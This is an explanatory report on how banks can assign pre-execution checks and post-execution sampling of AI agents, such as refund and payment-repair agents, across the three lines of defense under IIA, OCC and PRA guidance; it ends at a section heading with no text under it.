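# Placing pre-execution checks and post-execution sampling of AI agents across a bank's three lines of defense

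## The three lines of defense and the two points at which an agent's action can be checked

The three lines of defense is a standard model in banking for dividing up risk management within an organization. The first line consists of the business, operations and technology units that run an activity and own its risks. The second line consists of the risk management and compliance functions, which set standards for the first line and test it. The third line is internal audit, which assesses the other two lines and reports to the board's audit committee.

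Banks already apply the three lines of defense to people and conventional software, and they now have to fit AI agents into them. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to produce text and take actions in bank systems, such as releasing a payment. A bank can check such an action at two points. A pre-execution check is a control, automated or human, that can stop the action before it takes effect. Post-execution sampling is the review of a selection of completed actions to find errors and estimate how common they are. Assigning these checks to the three lines is difficult because supervisors expect the later lines to be independent of the first, but the people who know an agent best are usually in the deploying team. This is the first-line unit that put the agent to work and answers for its results.

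### Who does what when a bank refunds a fee

In a call center that uses no AI, a customer calls to complain that the bank charged a $35 overdraft fee by mistake. A clerk looks at the account, agrees, and credits the $35. The clerk, the supervisor and the head of the call center all belong to the first line. If they pay refunds the bank did not owe, or refuse refunds it did owe, they are responsible for fixing the problem.

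The compliance department, in the second line, writes the standard for when the bank owes a customer a refund. Every quarter, its staff check a sample of completed refunds to see whether the clerks followed the standard. Internal audit, in the third line, reviews the whole refund process less often, including compliance's quarterly tests, and reports its findings to the audit committee.

The IIA (the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body) says in a footnote to its 2020 version of the model that the lines' numbers do not imply a sequence and that all the roles operate at the same time. A refund need not pass through the three lines in turn, and most refunds reach the customer without anyone in compliance or audit seeing them.

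### Where the model came from

Nobody knows who invented the three lines model, according to Turner (2022) in *Three lines of defence*. The UK's regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority, first referred to it in a 2003 policy statement, which noted that a number of firms had already adopted it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank supervision, then made it a key part of its 2011 principles on operational risk, according to the Risk.net article *Three lines of defence model comes under attack*. The IIA's position paper followed in 2013. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) also describes three lines in its handbook for examiners, but uses its own names for them.

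In July 2020 the IIA revised the model and dropped "defense" from the name because, according to *IIA Issues Important Update to Three Lines Model* (2020), decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves. The Chartered IIA's *Explained*, written for British and Irish auditors, described the changes as "not radical". That seems right about the basic division of labor, but two passages in the 2020 text matter a good deal for anyone placing a check on an agent.

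The IIA treats the lines as roles rather than organizational units. A bank may blend first-line and second-line roles or separate them, and a single team, or even a single person, may hold both. The reviewer's department is therefore not enough to determine which line a check belongs to, and the reviewer's responsibilities matter more.

In the other passage, independence is a matter of degree. A bank's risk and compliance staff take part in management's decisions by supporting and challenging them, so in the IIA's view they are "never fully independent from management", even if they have a reporting line to the board, which regulators may require. Internal auditors are supposed to be fully independent of management. They make no management decisions and decline to give assurance on any activity that they run or have recently run.

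On July 8, 2026, the institute followed its 2020 text with a new statement on the model, which the IIA's *Statements of Position* lists as replacing the former position paper. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the new statement keeps the core structure and covers accountability, independence and coordination more fully. Many of the model's critics complain that banks cannot agree on where one line stops and the next begins.

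### One payment, from request to ledger

Suppose a company tells its bank to pay $62,000 to a supplier in York but leaves out the country code. The payment system cannot route the payment, so somebody has to repair it. Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm* describes an agent that BNY, the New York bank, has for this job. The agent reads the supplier's address, calls a mapping service to work out whether "York" means the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia, validates the country code, and submits the corrected payment for human review. The table follows a similar repair at an imaginary bank through to the end.

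| Step | What happens | What a checker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The payment system puts the payment in a repair queue | Keep payments of this type or size away from the agent |
| 2 | The agent reads the record and looks up the address | Restrict the records and tools that the agent can reach |
| 3 | The agent picks a country code and drafts the correction | Compare the draft with the customer's instruction and reject it |
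| 4 | The agent submits the corrected payment | Refuse it, or hold it until someone approves |
| 5 | The payment system releases the payment and posts the entry to the ledger | Review it, and start a recovery if it is wrong |
| 6 | The supplier's bank credits an account | Review it, and ask that bank for the money back |

The line falls between steps 4 and 5. A rule or a person can stop this particular payment until it is released. After that, a reviewer can only discover the mistake, and correcting it takes a second transaction. How much that matters depends on the action. The bank can usually reverse a mistaken $35 refund with another entry, because the refund is in its own books. A payment sent to the wrong country is at another bank, so getting it back depends on that bank's cooperation and on whether the money is still there.

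The agent may finish its part well before the action takes effect. If corrected payments wait in a batch that leaves at the end of the day, a check during the wait is still a pre-execution check. A manager's "approval" is a post-execution review if the system has already released the money when the approval screen is opened. Serine (2026), in *Is the Three Lines Model Still Valid in the Agentic Era?*, similarly frames the practical question for compliance staff as where in the process a human can stop, challenge or override the system. Serine co-founded a vendor, KLA Digital, and so has an interest in the subject, but the question is useful for examining any process diagram.

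### Control, testing and assurance

Risk management uses separate terms for the jobs of holding back a payment, finding out whether the hold works, and judging whether the bank has the right holds.

A control acts on the transaction. For example, a payment system limit that blocks any refund of $100 or more from the agent is a control, and so is a manager's approval of a large repair.

Testing shows whether a control would stop a bad payment, but doesn't itself stop one. A tester might submit a $140 refund in a copy of the system to see whether the limit stops it, or pull 50 large repairs from last month and check the time stamps to see whether each was approved before release. The IIA counts testing among the second line's roles.

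Assurance covers the whole arrangement. The IIA defines it as "independent confirmation and confidence". An auditor giving assurance on the repair agent would want to know whether $100 is a sensible limit, whether the testers understood what they were testing, and whether anyone acted on the results. The IIA allows that managers and second-line staff also provide assurance, but it gives internal audit's the most weight because auditors stand outside management. Deloitte's *Agentic AI in Banking* adds that in regulated settings assurance has to cover the process in which the agent works as well as the agent. For example, an agent might correctly repair every payment it receives while a faulty queue fails to send it a fifth of the payments that need repair.

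Post-execution sampling can serve as a control, as testing or as assurance. When a call-center supervisor reads 200 of the refunds an agent issued yesterday and reverses the incorrect ones, the review is a late control because it changes what happens to those accounts. Compliance staff who read the same 200 refunds to learn whether the supervisor catches errors are testing. An auditor might read them again, as part of assurance, to decide whether the audit committee can rely on compliance's results. A description of the sampling is therefore incomplete unless it includes who samples the agent's work and what they are trying to find out.

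### Maker-checker when the maker is an agent

Human pre-execution checks in banks commonly follow the maker-checker rule, under which one party prepares an action and a different party approves it. For example, when a clerk enters a payment of $80,000, the system holds it and will not accept an approval from the clerk's own login. A colleague compares the entry with the customer's instruction and either releases it or sends it back. A dishonest clerk therefore needs an accomplice, and a mistake gets through only if the colleague also misses it.

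BNY's repair process follows the maker-checker rule, with an agent as the maker. The bank has nearly 140 of what it calls "digital employees", and according to Microsoft, each has login credentials, an employee number and a supervisor who assigns its tasks and reviews its output. Because the agents have separate logins, a payment system can still require two identities for each release, which preserves the rule in form.

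The balance of work between maker and checker changes when an agent is the maker. Microsoft reports that payment validations at BNY used to take five or six minutes and now clear in under 30 seconds. This is a vendor's account of a customer, since Microsoft supplies BNY with cloud computing and AI tools. It is also unclear whether the 30 seconds include the human review. Either the reviewer looks only very briefly, or the slow part of the job has moved from the maker to the checker. *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that the industry has made complaints of this general kind to the Bank of England.

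Agents' errors also follow a different pattern from clerks' errors. Ten clerks who misread addresses will misread them in different ways, so a checker has a fair chance of noticing an unusual one. An agent that misunderstands "York" can repeat the mistake in every similar payment, and after the twentieth the wrong version may look normal. A bank might make the checker an agent too, to keep up with the volume. That would give the system its two logins, but the rule is useful only because the second party might see what the first missed, and two agents that run on the same model with similar instructions may well make the same mistake.

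The checker can also be wrong. At BNY, reviewers sent back some of the payments agent's correct responses out of habits from the way people used to do the work. According to Microsoft, the team responded with "coaching, recalibration, retraining". The number of rejections is therefore a poor measure of an agent's errors unless someone also reviews the rejections.

Maker-checker requires two parties, but both can belong to the same line of defense. The clerk who enters a payment and the colleague who approves it usually work in the same unit, as do an agent and the supervisor who assigns its tasks. A payment can therefore pass the check without review by anyone outside the first line.

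### An illustrative bank

Suppose a bank's agent takes 100,000 actions a month, or about one every 26 seconds around the clock. Most are small fee refunds and the rest are payment repairs. Suppose also that a human needs six minutes to review each one and that a full-time employee works 160 hours a month. Every figure in the table is invented for illustration.

| Type of action | Actions a month | Hours to review them all | Full-time staff |
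|---|---|---|---|
| Fee refunds under $100 | 90,000 | 9,000 | about 56 |
| Payment repairs under $50,000 | 9,500 | 950 | about 6 |
| Payment repairs of $50,000 or more | 500 | 50 | about a third of one |
| Total | 100,000 | 10,000 | about 62 |

If a person spent six minutes checking each action before it took effect, the bank would need about 62 full-time reviewers. A manual validation at BNY took roughly as long before the agent was introduced, so a bank that reviewed every action this thoroughly would pay for about as much labor as before. Checking only the 500 largest repairs would take 50 hours, or a third of one person's working month.

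The 500 large repairs are therefore an obvious place for a human pre-execution check, but they make up only 0.5% of the agent's actions and may not account for most of the money. They move at least $25 million a month, while the 9,500 smaller repairs could move up to $475 million. The refunds total less than $9 million, and no single mistake can cost more than $100, but the agent could repeat a mistake across thousands of customers. For the other 99,500 actions, the bank has to depend on automated checks, which can run on every action at little cost, and on sampling afterwards.

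### How far banks have got

An agent like this one would still be unusual. The Bank of England published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, on October 26. Of the 105 firms that completed it, 80% had deployed AI agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). About 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents for sensitive work such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, or expected to in the coming year. These figures cover insurers and investment firms as well as banks.

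In the United States, a KPMG survey in June 2026 found that 51% of banks were piloting agents, according to a Reuters report relayed by PYMNTS in *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026). A pilot may involve no live transactions, so this figure is little evidence of how many agents can move money. By October, three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about their use of advanced AI. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports from unnamed sources that one question was whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems.

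## What US rules say about independent checking

The most detailed US rules on who may check whom inside a bank are in the OCC's *Appendix D to Part 30*, guidelines for large banks that the agency calls its heightened standards. The OCC adopted them in 2014 in response to the 2008 financial crisis, and they don't mention AI. But the eight categories of risk they cover include operational risk and compliance risk. A bank that refunds the wrong customers has an operational problem, and perhaps a compliance problem too, whether a clerk or an AI agent made the mistake.

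Although appendix D consists of guidelines, the OCC can take enforcement action under them. The guidelines apply to banks with average total assets of $50 billion or more. Suppose the illustrative bank, whose agent issues 90,000 refunds and repairs 10,000 payments a month, has assets of $200 billion (like the others, an invented figure). The bank would then have to organize its checking as appendix D describes.

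### Which teams count as front line units

Appendix D divides a bank into front line units, independent risk management and internal audit. A team accountable for one of the eight kinds of risk is a front line unit if it works to earn revenue or reduce expenses, provides operational support for delivering products and services to customers, or provides technology services to another unit that the guidelines cover. Legal departments are ordinarily exempt.

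The words about technology services matter most for agents. Engineers who build an agent for the call center are a front line unit under appendix D if they are accountable for any of the risk, although they may never speak to a customer or touch an account and might consider themselves neutral suppliers. In that case, their tests of the agent are the first line checking its own work.

The same wording also covers the tools that checkers use. If compliance asks these engineers for another agent to review the refund agent's work, the engineers are providing a technology service to compliance, which is also front-line work. Compliance can still own the review, but it depends on the first line for the tool, so it needs its own way to check whether the tool works.

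The definition applies to any unit "or function thereof", so part of a department can be front line when the rest is not. If, to save money, the compliance department used an agent to close customer complaints, the staff running it would probably be doing front-line work inside a second-line department. Appendix D has no such example, and a bank could disagree. The table gives the likely position of some teams at the illustrative bank.

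| Team | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Call-center team that uses the agent for refunds | Front line unit | It serves customers, and the agent is there to reduce expenses |
| Payment operations team that uses the agent for repairs | Front line unit | It provides operational support |
| Engineers who build and maintain the agent | Front line unit | They provide technology services to both teams |
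| Quality reviewers who sample refunds for the head of the call center | Front line unit | They support the call center, and a front line executive oversees them |
| Compliance testers who report to the chief risk executive | Independent risk management | They monitor risks across the bank, outside the front line's chain of command |

The quality reviewers are the team a bank is most likely to place in the wrong line of defense. They may be strict and may have had no part in building the agent, but they report to the person whose results they grade.

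### Reporting lines as the test of independence

The OCC defines the independence of risk management by four conditions about reporting lines. The board or its risk committee approves the risk governance framework, the bank's written scheme for who manages which risks. Each chief risk executive has unrestricted access to the board. The board or its risk committee decides on that executive's appointment, removal and pay. No front line unit executive oversees any risk management unit.

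Technology services are front-line work, so a bank's chief technology officer would ordinarily be a front line executive. Under the bar on such executives, agent testers in a center run by that officer could not count as independent risk management, however skilled they were and however little they had to do with the builders. A single center would be convenient because few people at a bank know how to test an agent, and the bank could keep it for first-line testing. To get second-line testing from the same people, the bank would have to move them under a chief risk executive, who sits one level below the chief executive.

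Internal audit has similar protection, and must be independent of both risk management and the front line. The board's audit committee approves the audit charter and plans, and decides on the chief audit executive's appointment, removal and pay. Either the committee or the chief executive supervises the chief audit executive on administrative matters. No front line executive may oversee internal audit either.

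The OCC's idea of independence differs from the IIA's, in which the lines are roles and a single team may hold more than one. The OCC attaches independence to units and the people who run them, so an examiner can verify most of it from an organization chart and some board minutes. That makes it hard to fake, but it also omits a good deal. For example, a compliance tester with a fully independent reporting line could take the list of refunds from the deploying team, apply that team's own criteria and agree with every result, and still meet all four conditions.

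### The duties of each unit

The three lists of duties in appendix D partly make up for this. Front line units have to assess and manage all the risks of their own activities, and they answer to the chief executive and the board for doing so. They must also write policies that include risk limits, follow both those policies and the ones risk management sets, and keep enough staff to do the work. A unit set up to assist them may help, but they remain responsible. The team deploying an agent therefore cannot leave checking it to compliance. If the bank wants a person to approve each of the 500 largest repairs, the team has to provide the 50 hours of staff time a month.

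Front line units also monitor whether they are within their limits, and report to risk management at least quarterly. Quarterly reporting suits a loan book better than an agent. The illustrative agent takes about 300,000 actions a quarter. If it began to misread a refund rule the day after a report, a bank that reports only quarterly might not inform its risk managers for three months. Under a footnote, banks should monitor and report more often where the size or volatility of a risk makes it necessary, and an agent that can repeat one error thousands of times seems an obvious case. The bank also needs a protocol for when to inform management, risk management, audit and the OCC that a unit has breached a limit.

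Independent risk management has to assess risks and issues independently of the front line and report disagreements. If its view of a risk differs significantly from a front line unit's, it has to inform the chief executive and either the board or its risk committee. If its view differs from the chief executive's, it has to inform the board or the committee.

The duty to report disagreements is the best argument in appendix D for sampling by the second line, although the guidelines never mention sampling. Risk managers can hardly dispute the deploying team's error rate without an estimate of their own. Suppose the deploying team reviews some refunds and reports that 0.4% are wrong, which would be 360 a month. Compliance draws a separate sample and estimates 2%, or 1,800 a month. The board may need to hear about a difference of that size. If compliance had only rechecked the arithmetic in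 the team's report, it would also have arrived at 0.4% and had no disagreement to escalate.

Appendix D does not prescribe a method. It requires risk managers to monitor a front line unit's compliance with its own limits only "when necessary due to the level and type of risk". A careful review of how the deploying team samples might be enough for an agent that does little harm when it fails, but it seems less likely to be enough for an agent that repairs payments.

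Internal audit evaluates the policies and procedures of the front line and risk management, and whether both units follow them. It keeps a complete inventory of the bank's material processes, which should still include a process after an agent takes it over. When auditors report a material issue to the audit committee, they have to identify its root cause, determine whether the cause affects one unit or several, and judge how promptly the front line and risk management find and resolve problems. Checking whether several units are affected is especially important for agents because if two departments use agents that run on the same language model, a fault in one may well be present in the other, and neither department has much reason to look at the other's errors. Internal audit, an outside party or both also assess the whole governance framework at least once a year.

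The OCC also expects a front line unit's pay to reflect the severity of the issues that risk management and audit identify there, and how quickly the unit corrects them. This expectation does not cover errors that a team finds in its own samples, though a bank may choose to count them. This gives a team that deploys an agent some reason to find its own mistakes before anyone else does.

### The proposal to exempt most covered banks

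The illustrative bank may not have to follow these standards for much longer. In the Federal Register (2025) of December 30, the OCC proposed raising the threshold from $50 billion to $700 billion. This would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to eight and, because some belong to the same group, the number of separate banking organizations from 31 to five. The comment period ended on March 2, 2026. The codified text still had the $50 billion threshold in late August, and there appears to be no final rule as of early December, so a bank with $200 billion in assets remains covered for now.

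The OCC wants the change because it considers the standards so prescriptive that only the largest and most complex banks can justify the burden. It says exempt banks could tailor roles to their own business and try new ways of managing risk, and their boards would have more time for strategy and for overseeing management. The OCC would still expect these banks to have robust risk governance. It would also keep its power to apply the standards to a smaller bank whose operations are highly complex or unusually risky, but expects to do so only in extraordinary circumstances. A bank would be unlikely to qualify just because it let a few AI agents issue refunds up to a set limit.

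In questions 14 to 19 of the Federal Register notice, the OCC asks about other possible changes for the eight banks that would remain. It asks whether to clarify the three units' roles or give banks more freedom to assign them, whether to remove any duties, and whether the definitions of the units are right. It asks whether to exclude legal departments from the front line outright, and whether to exclude any other units. It also asks how the three units use innovative technologies to meet their responsibilities, and whether the guidelines should take account of this.

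The answers could change whether the engineers who build agents count as front line. If the OCC removed technology units from the definition of the front line, the bar on front line executives would no longer prevent a chief technology officer from overseeing second-line testers. The OCC has only invited suggestions and has not proposed this change. In question 5, it also asks whether to rescind the guidelines altogether.

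Question 26 concerns boards but bears just as directly on checking. Under the current text, directors may rely on reports from risk management and internal audit when they challenge management's decisions. The OCC asks whether to clarify that they may also rely on reports from front line units. Directors presumably read such reports already, and the deploying team often knows its agent best. But if the board relied on the team's own error rate to challenge that team, the bank would find it easier to go without a second-line estimate.

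A bank outside appendix D must still meet the OCC's general safety and soundness standards, which are in appendix A to the same regulation. The proposal would not change appendix A. It calls for an internal audit system that suits the bank's size and provides for independence and objectivity. A bank too small for a full audit department can use independent reviews of its key controls instead. Appendix A has no counterpart to appendix D's definition of a front line unit or its conditions for a chief risk executive. The OCC can also act against unsafe or unsound practices at a bank of any size, and the Federal Reserve has separate rules on risk committees for large bank holding companies.

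### Model risk guidance that leaves agents out

Model risk is the risk of harm from decisions that rely on a model's output. To limit it, banks commonly have specialists, called validators, examine a model before the business uses it. On April 17, 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve issued the new text as SR 26-2, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to choose controls for such systems under their general risk management and governance practices.

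Because of the exclusion, the guidance may cover only some of the systems that handle a payment. Suppose the illustrative bank's agent drafts a correction to a $62,000 payment. A fixed rule sends it to a human approver because it is above $50,000, and a statistical model scores it for fraud. The guidance covers the fraud model but not the agent, and it doesn't cover the fixed rule because the agencies exclude deterministic rules. Validators following the guidance would therefore have reason to examine the fraud model but not the agent, even though the agent chose the country code.

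Banks may well apply parts of the guidance to agents anyway, and its advice on independence is useful. The agencies call for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise, the independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organization to get changes made. They warn of conflicts of interest where the incentives of developers and validators differ. But they consider that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review, not on how the bank organizes its risk management. Where internal audit is involved, it generally evaluates the validators' work rather than repeating it.

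Appendix D instead uses the reporting structure to determine whether a unit is independent. Each approach addresses a failure that the other misses. Requiring rigor addresses the compliance tester who copies the deploying team's criteria and agrees with everything, while a separate reporting line protects the expert who can see what is wrong with the agent but works for the executive who promised the savings.

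The guidance has little force even over the models it covers. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that examiners will not criticize a bank for failing to comply, though the agencies may still act on violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

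American Banker's opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the agencies for excluding agents without replacing the old expectations. It predicts that examiners will still ask banks how they test agents and provide effective challenge. The prediction looks sound given a Reuters report relayed by Tolomia (2026) in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*. Citing three people with knowledge of the matter, Reuters reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine examination and ask about governance, vendors and kill switches. In April, the agencies also promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents. It is unclear whether they have.

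### The OCC's framework for examiners

On November 4, 2026, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54) announced a supervisory framework for banks' use of AI, which gives the agency's examiners something more definite to work from. The framework is already in force, and the OCC intends to update it regularly. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, along with their promise and rapidly advancing capabilities, so the term covers even an agent that refunds overdraft fees.

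The framework creates no obligations for banks. Newsroom America reports in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out in a note to clients, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), that it still gives banks an idea of what examiners may consider. Banks therefore have good reason to prepare answers to the likely questions, even though law firms have a commercial interest in clients' concerns about examinations.

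The framework's main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. Higher-consequence uses may warrant less autonomy for the agent, more direct human oversight and more independent validation. The agent's technical sophistication matters less than these consequences. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

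The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. According to Morrison Foerster, relevant factors could include whether the bank can reverse the action, how it affects customers and the bank's finances, how autonomous the agent is, and how broad its permissions are. By these criteria, the illustrative bank's agent would probably belong in two tiers, a lower one for refunds and a higher one for repairs, which are larger and harder to reverse. A single rating would be too strict for the refunds or too lax for the repairs.

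The OCC distinguishes two forms of human control. A human in the loop reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect, which makes this a human pre-execution check. A human on the loop actively monitors the system and has both the authority and the practical ability to intervene.

Post-execution sampling does not fit either description well. Someone who reviews yesterday's refunds cannot intervene in them, although a reviewer with the power to suspend the agent could prevent similar refunds today. Sampling fits better under performance monitoring and testing, which are separate components of the framework. A bank whose only human involvement is reviewing a monthly sample may have difficulty justifying a claim to an examiner that it has a human on the loop.

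The framework leaves banks a lot of room to decide who does the checking. Morrison Foerster reports that the range, rigor, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is. Banks may draw on some principles of model risk management, but they may adapt the independence of the work to an agent's consequences, its unpredictability, how fast it changes and how far it relies on outside models. A bank can therefore set the degree of independence for each agent. For example, the deploying team might itself test an agent that drafts internal memos, while the second line tests one that repairs payments.

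The framework's structure also suggests that the OCC keeps the usual distinction between a control and the testing of it. The framework groups its components into six pillars. Human-in-the-loop controls fall under control and oversight. Testing falls under assurance, along with documentation, vendor risk, and a component that combines internal audit with independent challenge. The assurance pillar is meant to provide evidence that the controls continue to work.

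Appendix D still applies. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and it does not require banks to define a separate risk appetite for it. An agent's mistakes therefore count as operational or compliance risk, as a person's would, and at a covered bank they fall under the same reporting lines and duties as other risks.

### A higher bar for criticism

Examiners may now find it harder to act on what they learn. On August 27, 2026, the OCC and the FDIC adopted a joint rule on when examiners may formally criticize a bank. The rule directs examiners to focus on material financial risks and limits supervisory lookbacks, or reviews of past activity (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The regulators want less focus on concerns about process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize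 Banks*.

The OCC also revised and, for the first time, published its policy on "matters requiring attention", the formal notices in which examiners direct a bank to correct a deficiency. According to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, the agency may take enforcement action against a large or complex bank for practices that would not lead to the same action at a community bank.

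A serious argument for the change is that examiners who spend their time on the wording of a policy may miss losses building up on the balance sheet. In its December proposal on the heightened standards, the OCC quoted Jeremy Newell's testimony at a 2023 congressional hearing on that year's bank failures. Newell said that supervisors had come to concentrate overwhelmingly on risk management processes and committees rather than on the financial condition those processes are supposed to protect.

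The drawback is that banks must handle more of everything else themselves. Sanneh (2026), in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*, reports that the rule gives them more of the responsibility for managing downside risk. This matters for independent checking because such checking is a matter of process.

Suppose the illustrative bank's deploying team samples its own refunds and nobody in compliance samples them. If 2% of the refunds are wrong and each is under $100, the errors affect 1,800 customers' accounts a month, but the bank loses less than $180,000, which is trivial beside its $200 billion in assets. An examiner looking for material financial risk would have little to criticize. The OCC's revised policy still covers issues that materially affect compliance with the law, so the examiner might have grounds to criticize the bank if the errors broke a consumer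 protection rule.

An examiner would have better grounds with payment repairs, because far more money is at stake. But the examiner would probably have to show that the lack of a second-line sample exposes the bank to a material loss, and that sample would have provided the best evidence of how often the agent makes mistakes.

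## What the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority expects on independence

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises UK banks for safety and soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how they treat customers. Neither has a separate rulebook for AI agents, so a bank has to use several documents, written mostly with people and conventional models in mind, to decide who may check an agent.

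Those documents differ in force. The PRA Rulebook binds banks, and the PRA can fine a bank that breaks it. A supervisory statement sets out the PRA's expectations. A bank that falls short of them has not broken a rule for that reason alone, but its supervisors may press it to improve. Slides, minutes and summaries of meetings create no duties, though they may indicate what supervisors will ask next.

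### Which banks SS1/23 covers

The PRA gives its fullest account of independent checking in supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), in effect since May 17, 2024. It covers UK-incorporated banks, building societies and some investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital, the financial cushion they must hold against losses. Other banks calculate it with standard formulas.

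SS1/23 applies to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate regulatory capital, whether or not they use AI. A bank with even one approved credit risk model has to apply it to every model it uses, including those it buys. If a bank uses only the standard formulas, it is out of scope even if AI agents repair all its payments.

The PRA had proposed to cover all UK banks. It explained in *PS6/23* (2023), its response to the consultation, that it had narrowed the scope because it had not yet defined the smaller firms that would get simpler rules. It promised an update for the banks left out, and pointed out that a bank of any size must already manage model risk as it would any other risk.

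Suppose the illustrative bank, which is American, has a UK subsidiary with permission to use its own credit risk model, and the subsidiary's payments team uses the same agent as the parent. SS1/23 would apply to the subsidiary. It would not apply to a London branch, although the PRA invites branches to consider the principles in SS1/23.

### Whether an agent counts as a model

The PRA defines a model as a quantitative way of turning input data into output that draws on theories, techniques and assumptions from fields such as statistics, economics, finance or mathematics. Both the input and the output may be qualitative. Several banks objected during the consultation that this definition was wider than the US one at the time. The PRA replied that it wanted to include AI with qualitative output, such as systems that recommend products to customers.

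A language model fits this definition well because it uses statistical patterns to turn one text into another. The PRA also describes model outputs as estimates, forecasts, predictions or projections. When the agent reads "York" and picks the United Kingdom, it is in effect predicting what the customer meant. The bank then uses that prediction in a business decision, which in SS1/23 includes decisions about everyday banking operations.

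The agent's action fits SS1/23's definition of a model less well. Releasing a payment is an event in a payment system, not an estimate, and an agent's login is not a quantitative method. SS1/23 does not mention agents, so a bank could argue about where the model ends. The most natural reading is that SS1/23 covers part of an agent, as this table shows for the subsidiary's payment repairs.

| Part of the process | Likely position under SS1/23 |
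|---|---|
| Language model that picks the country code | A model, which needs independent validation |
| Software that passes the choice to the payment system | A supporting system, which the bank has to verify |
| Rule that sends repairs of $50,000 or more to a person | Too simple to count as a model, but it needs documented controls |
| Agent's login and permissions | Outside the definition, and subject to the general rules on risk control |
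| Human approver | Outside the definition, though the approver's rejections are useful evidence about the model |

The PRA asks banks to consider applying the relevant parts of SS1/23 to complex rule-based methods that have a material bearing on decisions. Its examples include electronic trading systems and systems for detecting money laundering. By contrast, the US agencies' 2026 guidance on model risk excludes both deterministic rules and agents.

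A bank that validated only the language model would miss some important failures. For example, an agent might always pick the right country code but submit some payments twice. The PRA expects banks to verify that a model's code and its integration with other systems work as intended, which should catch at least some such errors.

### What independent and effective challenge means

The fourth of SS1/23's five principles calls for a validation process that provides "ongoing, independent, and effective challenge" to how a bank develops and uses its models.

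For the challenge to be independent, validators should take no part in developing a model and have no stake in whether the bank approves it. In the background chapter of SS1/23, the PRA suggests several ways to achieve this. Validators could have separate reporting lines and incentives from developers, or an independent party could review their test results. But under the principle itself, banks with permission to use internal capital models must show independence by giving validators separate reporting lines from developers and model owners. SS1/23 covers only banks with that permission, so all of them need separate reporting lines, and the alternatives matter mainly to banks that follow the principles voluntarily.

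To be effective, validators also need technical expertise and enough knowledge of the business to judge whether a model suits its purpose. They should have access to the board or its committees, and the standing and incentives to report bad news promptly. Whoever approves the model should make sure the bank acts on the validators' recommendations. A validator who reports to the chief risk officer but has no experience of payment repairs would therefore meet the standard for independence but not for effectiveness.

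Sampling supports the ongoing part of the challenge. The PRA allows a model's owners, users or developers to monitor its performance, so the subsidiary's payments team may sample its own agent's repairs. But validators share responsibility for monitoring and should judge whether it is adequate, and someone independent should review the reports.

SS1/23 does not specify whether that reviewer must look at any payments. But the PRA expects boards to set a tolerance for errors. A reviewer who only rechecks the payments team's arithmetic, as in the earlier refund example, could not tell whether the true error rate exceeded that tolerance. A validator probably could not give the "objective, unbiased, and critical opinion" that the PRA wants without examining some repairs directly.

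Under SS1/23, internal audit periodically assesses whether the whole framework for managing model risk is effective and reports its findings to the board. Auditors should verify that validation is adequate for the level of risk, and that validators have the experience, standing and incentives to be objective. If the subsidiary's validators accepted the payments team's error rate without looking at any payments, the auditors should find out.

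### Models that a bank buys or borrows

A bank that buys a language model remains responsible for the model's risks. The PRA expects the bank to satisfy itself that the vendor's model has been validated to the bank's own standards, to validate its own use of the model, and to monitor the model's performance using the bank's own results. The PRA accepts that vendors need not disclose proprietary information, but the bank must have enough documentation to validate how it uses the product.

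Many UK firms seem to fall short of this. A joint Bank of England and FCA survey in October 2026 found that 53% of the AI systems firms consider most important came from third parties, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report. Only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. Validators who cannot see inside a model can still compare the agent's repairs with the customers' instructions, so a sample of completed actions may be their best evidence.

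The illustrative subsidiary gets its agent from its parent. SS1/23 lets a subsidiary rely on its parent group's validation if the group's standards match the PRA's, the data and assumptions are relevant to the subsidiary, and the validation is rigorous enough for the model's importance to the subsidiary alone. But a footnote describes the parent group as a UK group, so this may not cover a subsidiary with an American parent.

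### The Rulebook's requirements for every bank

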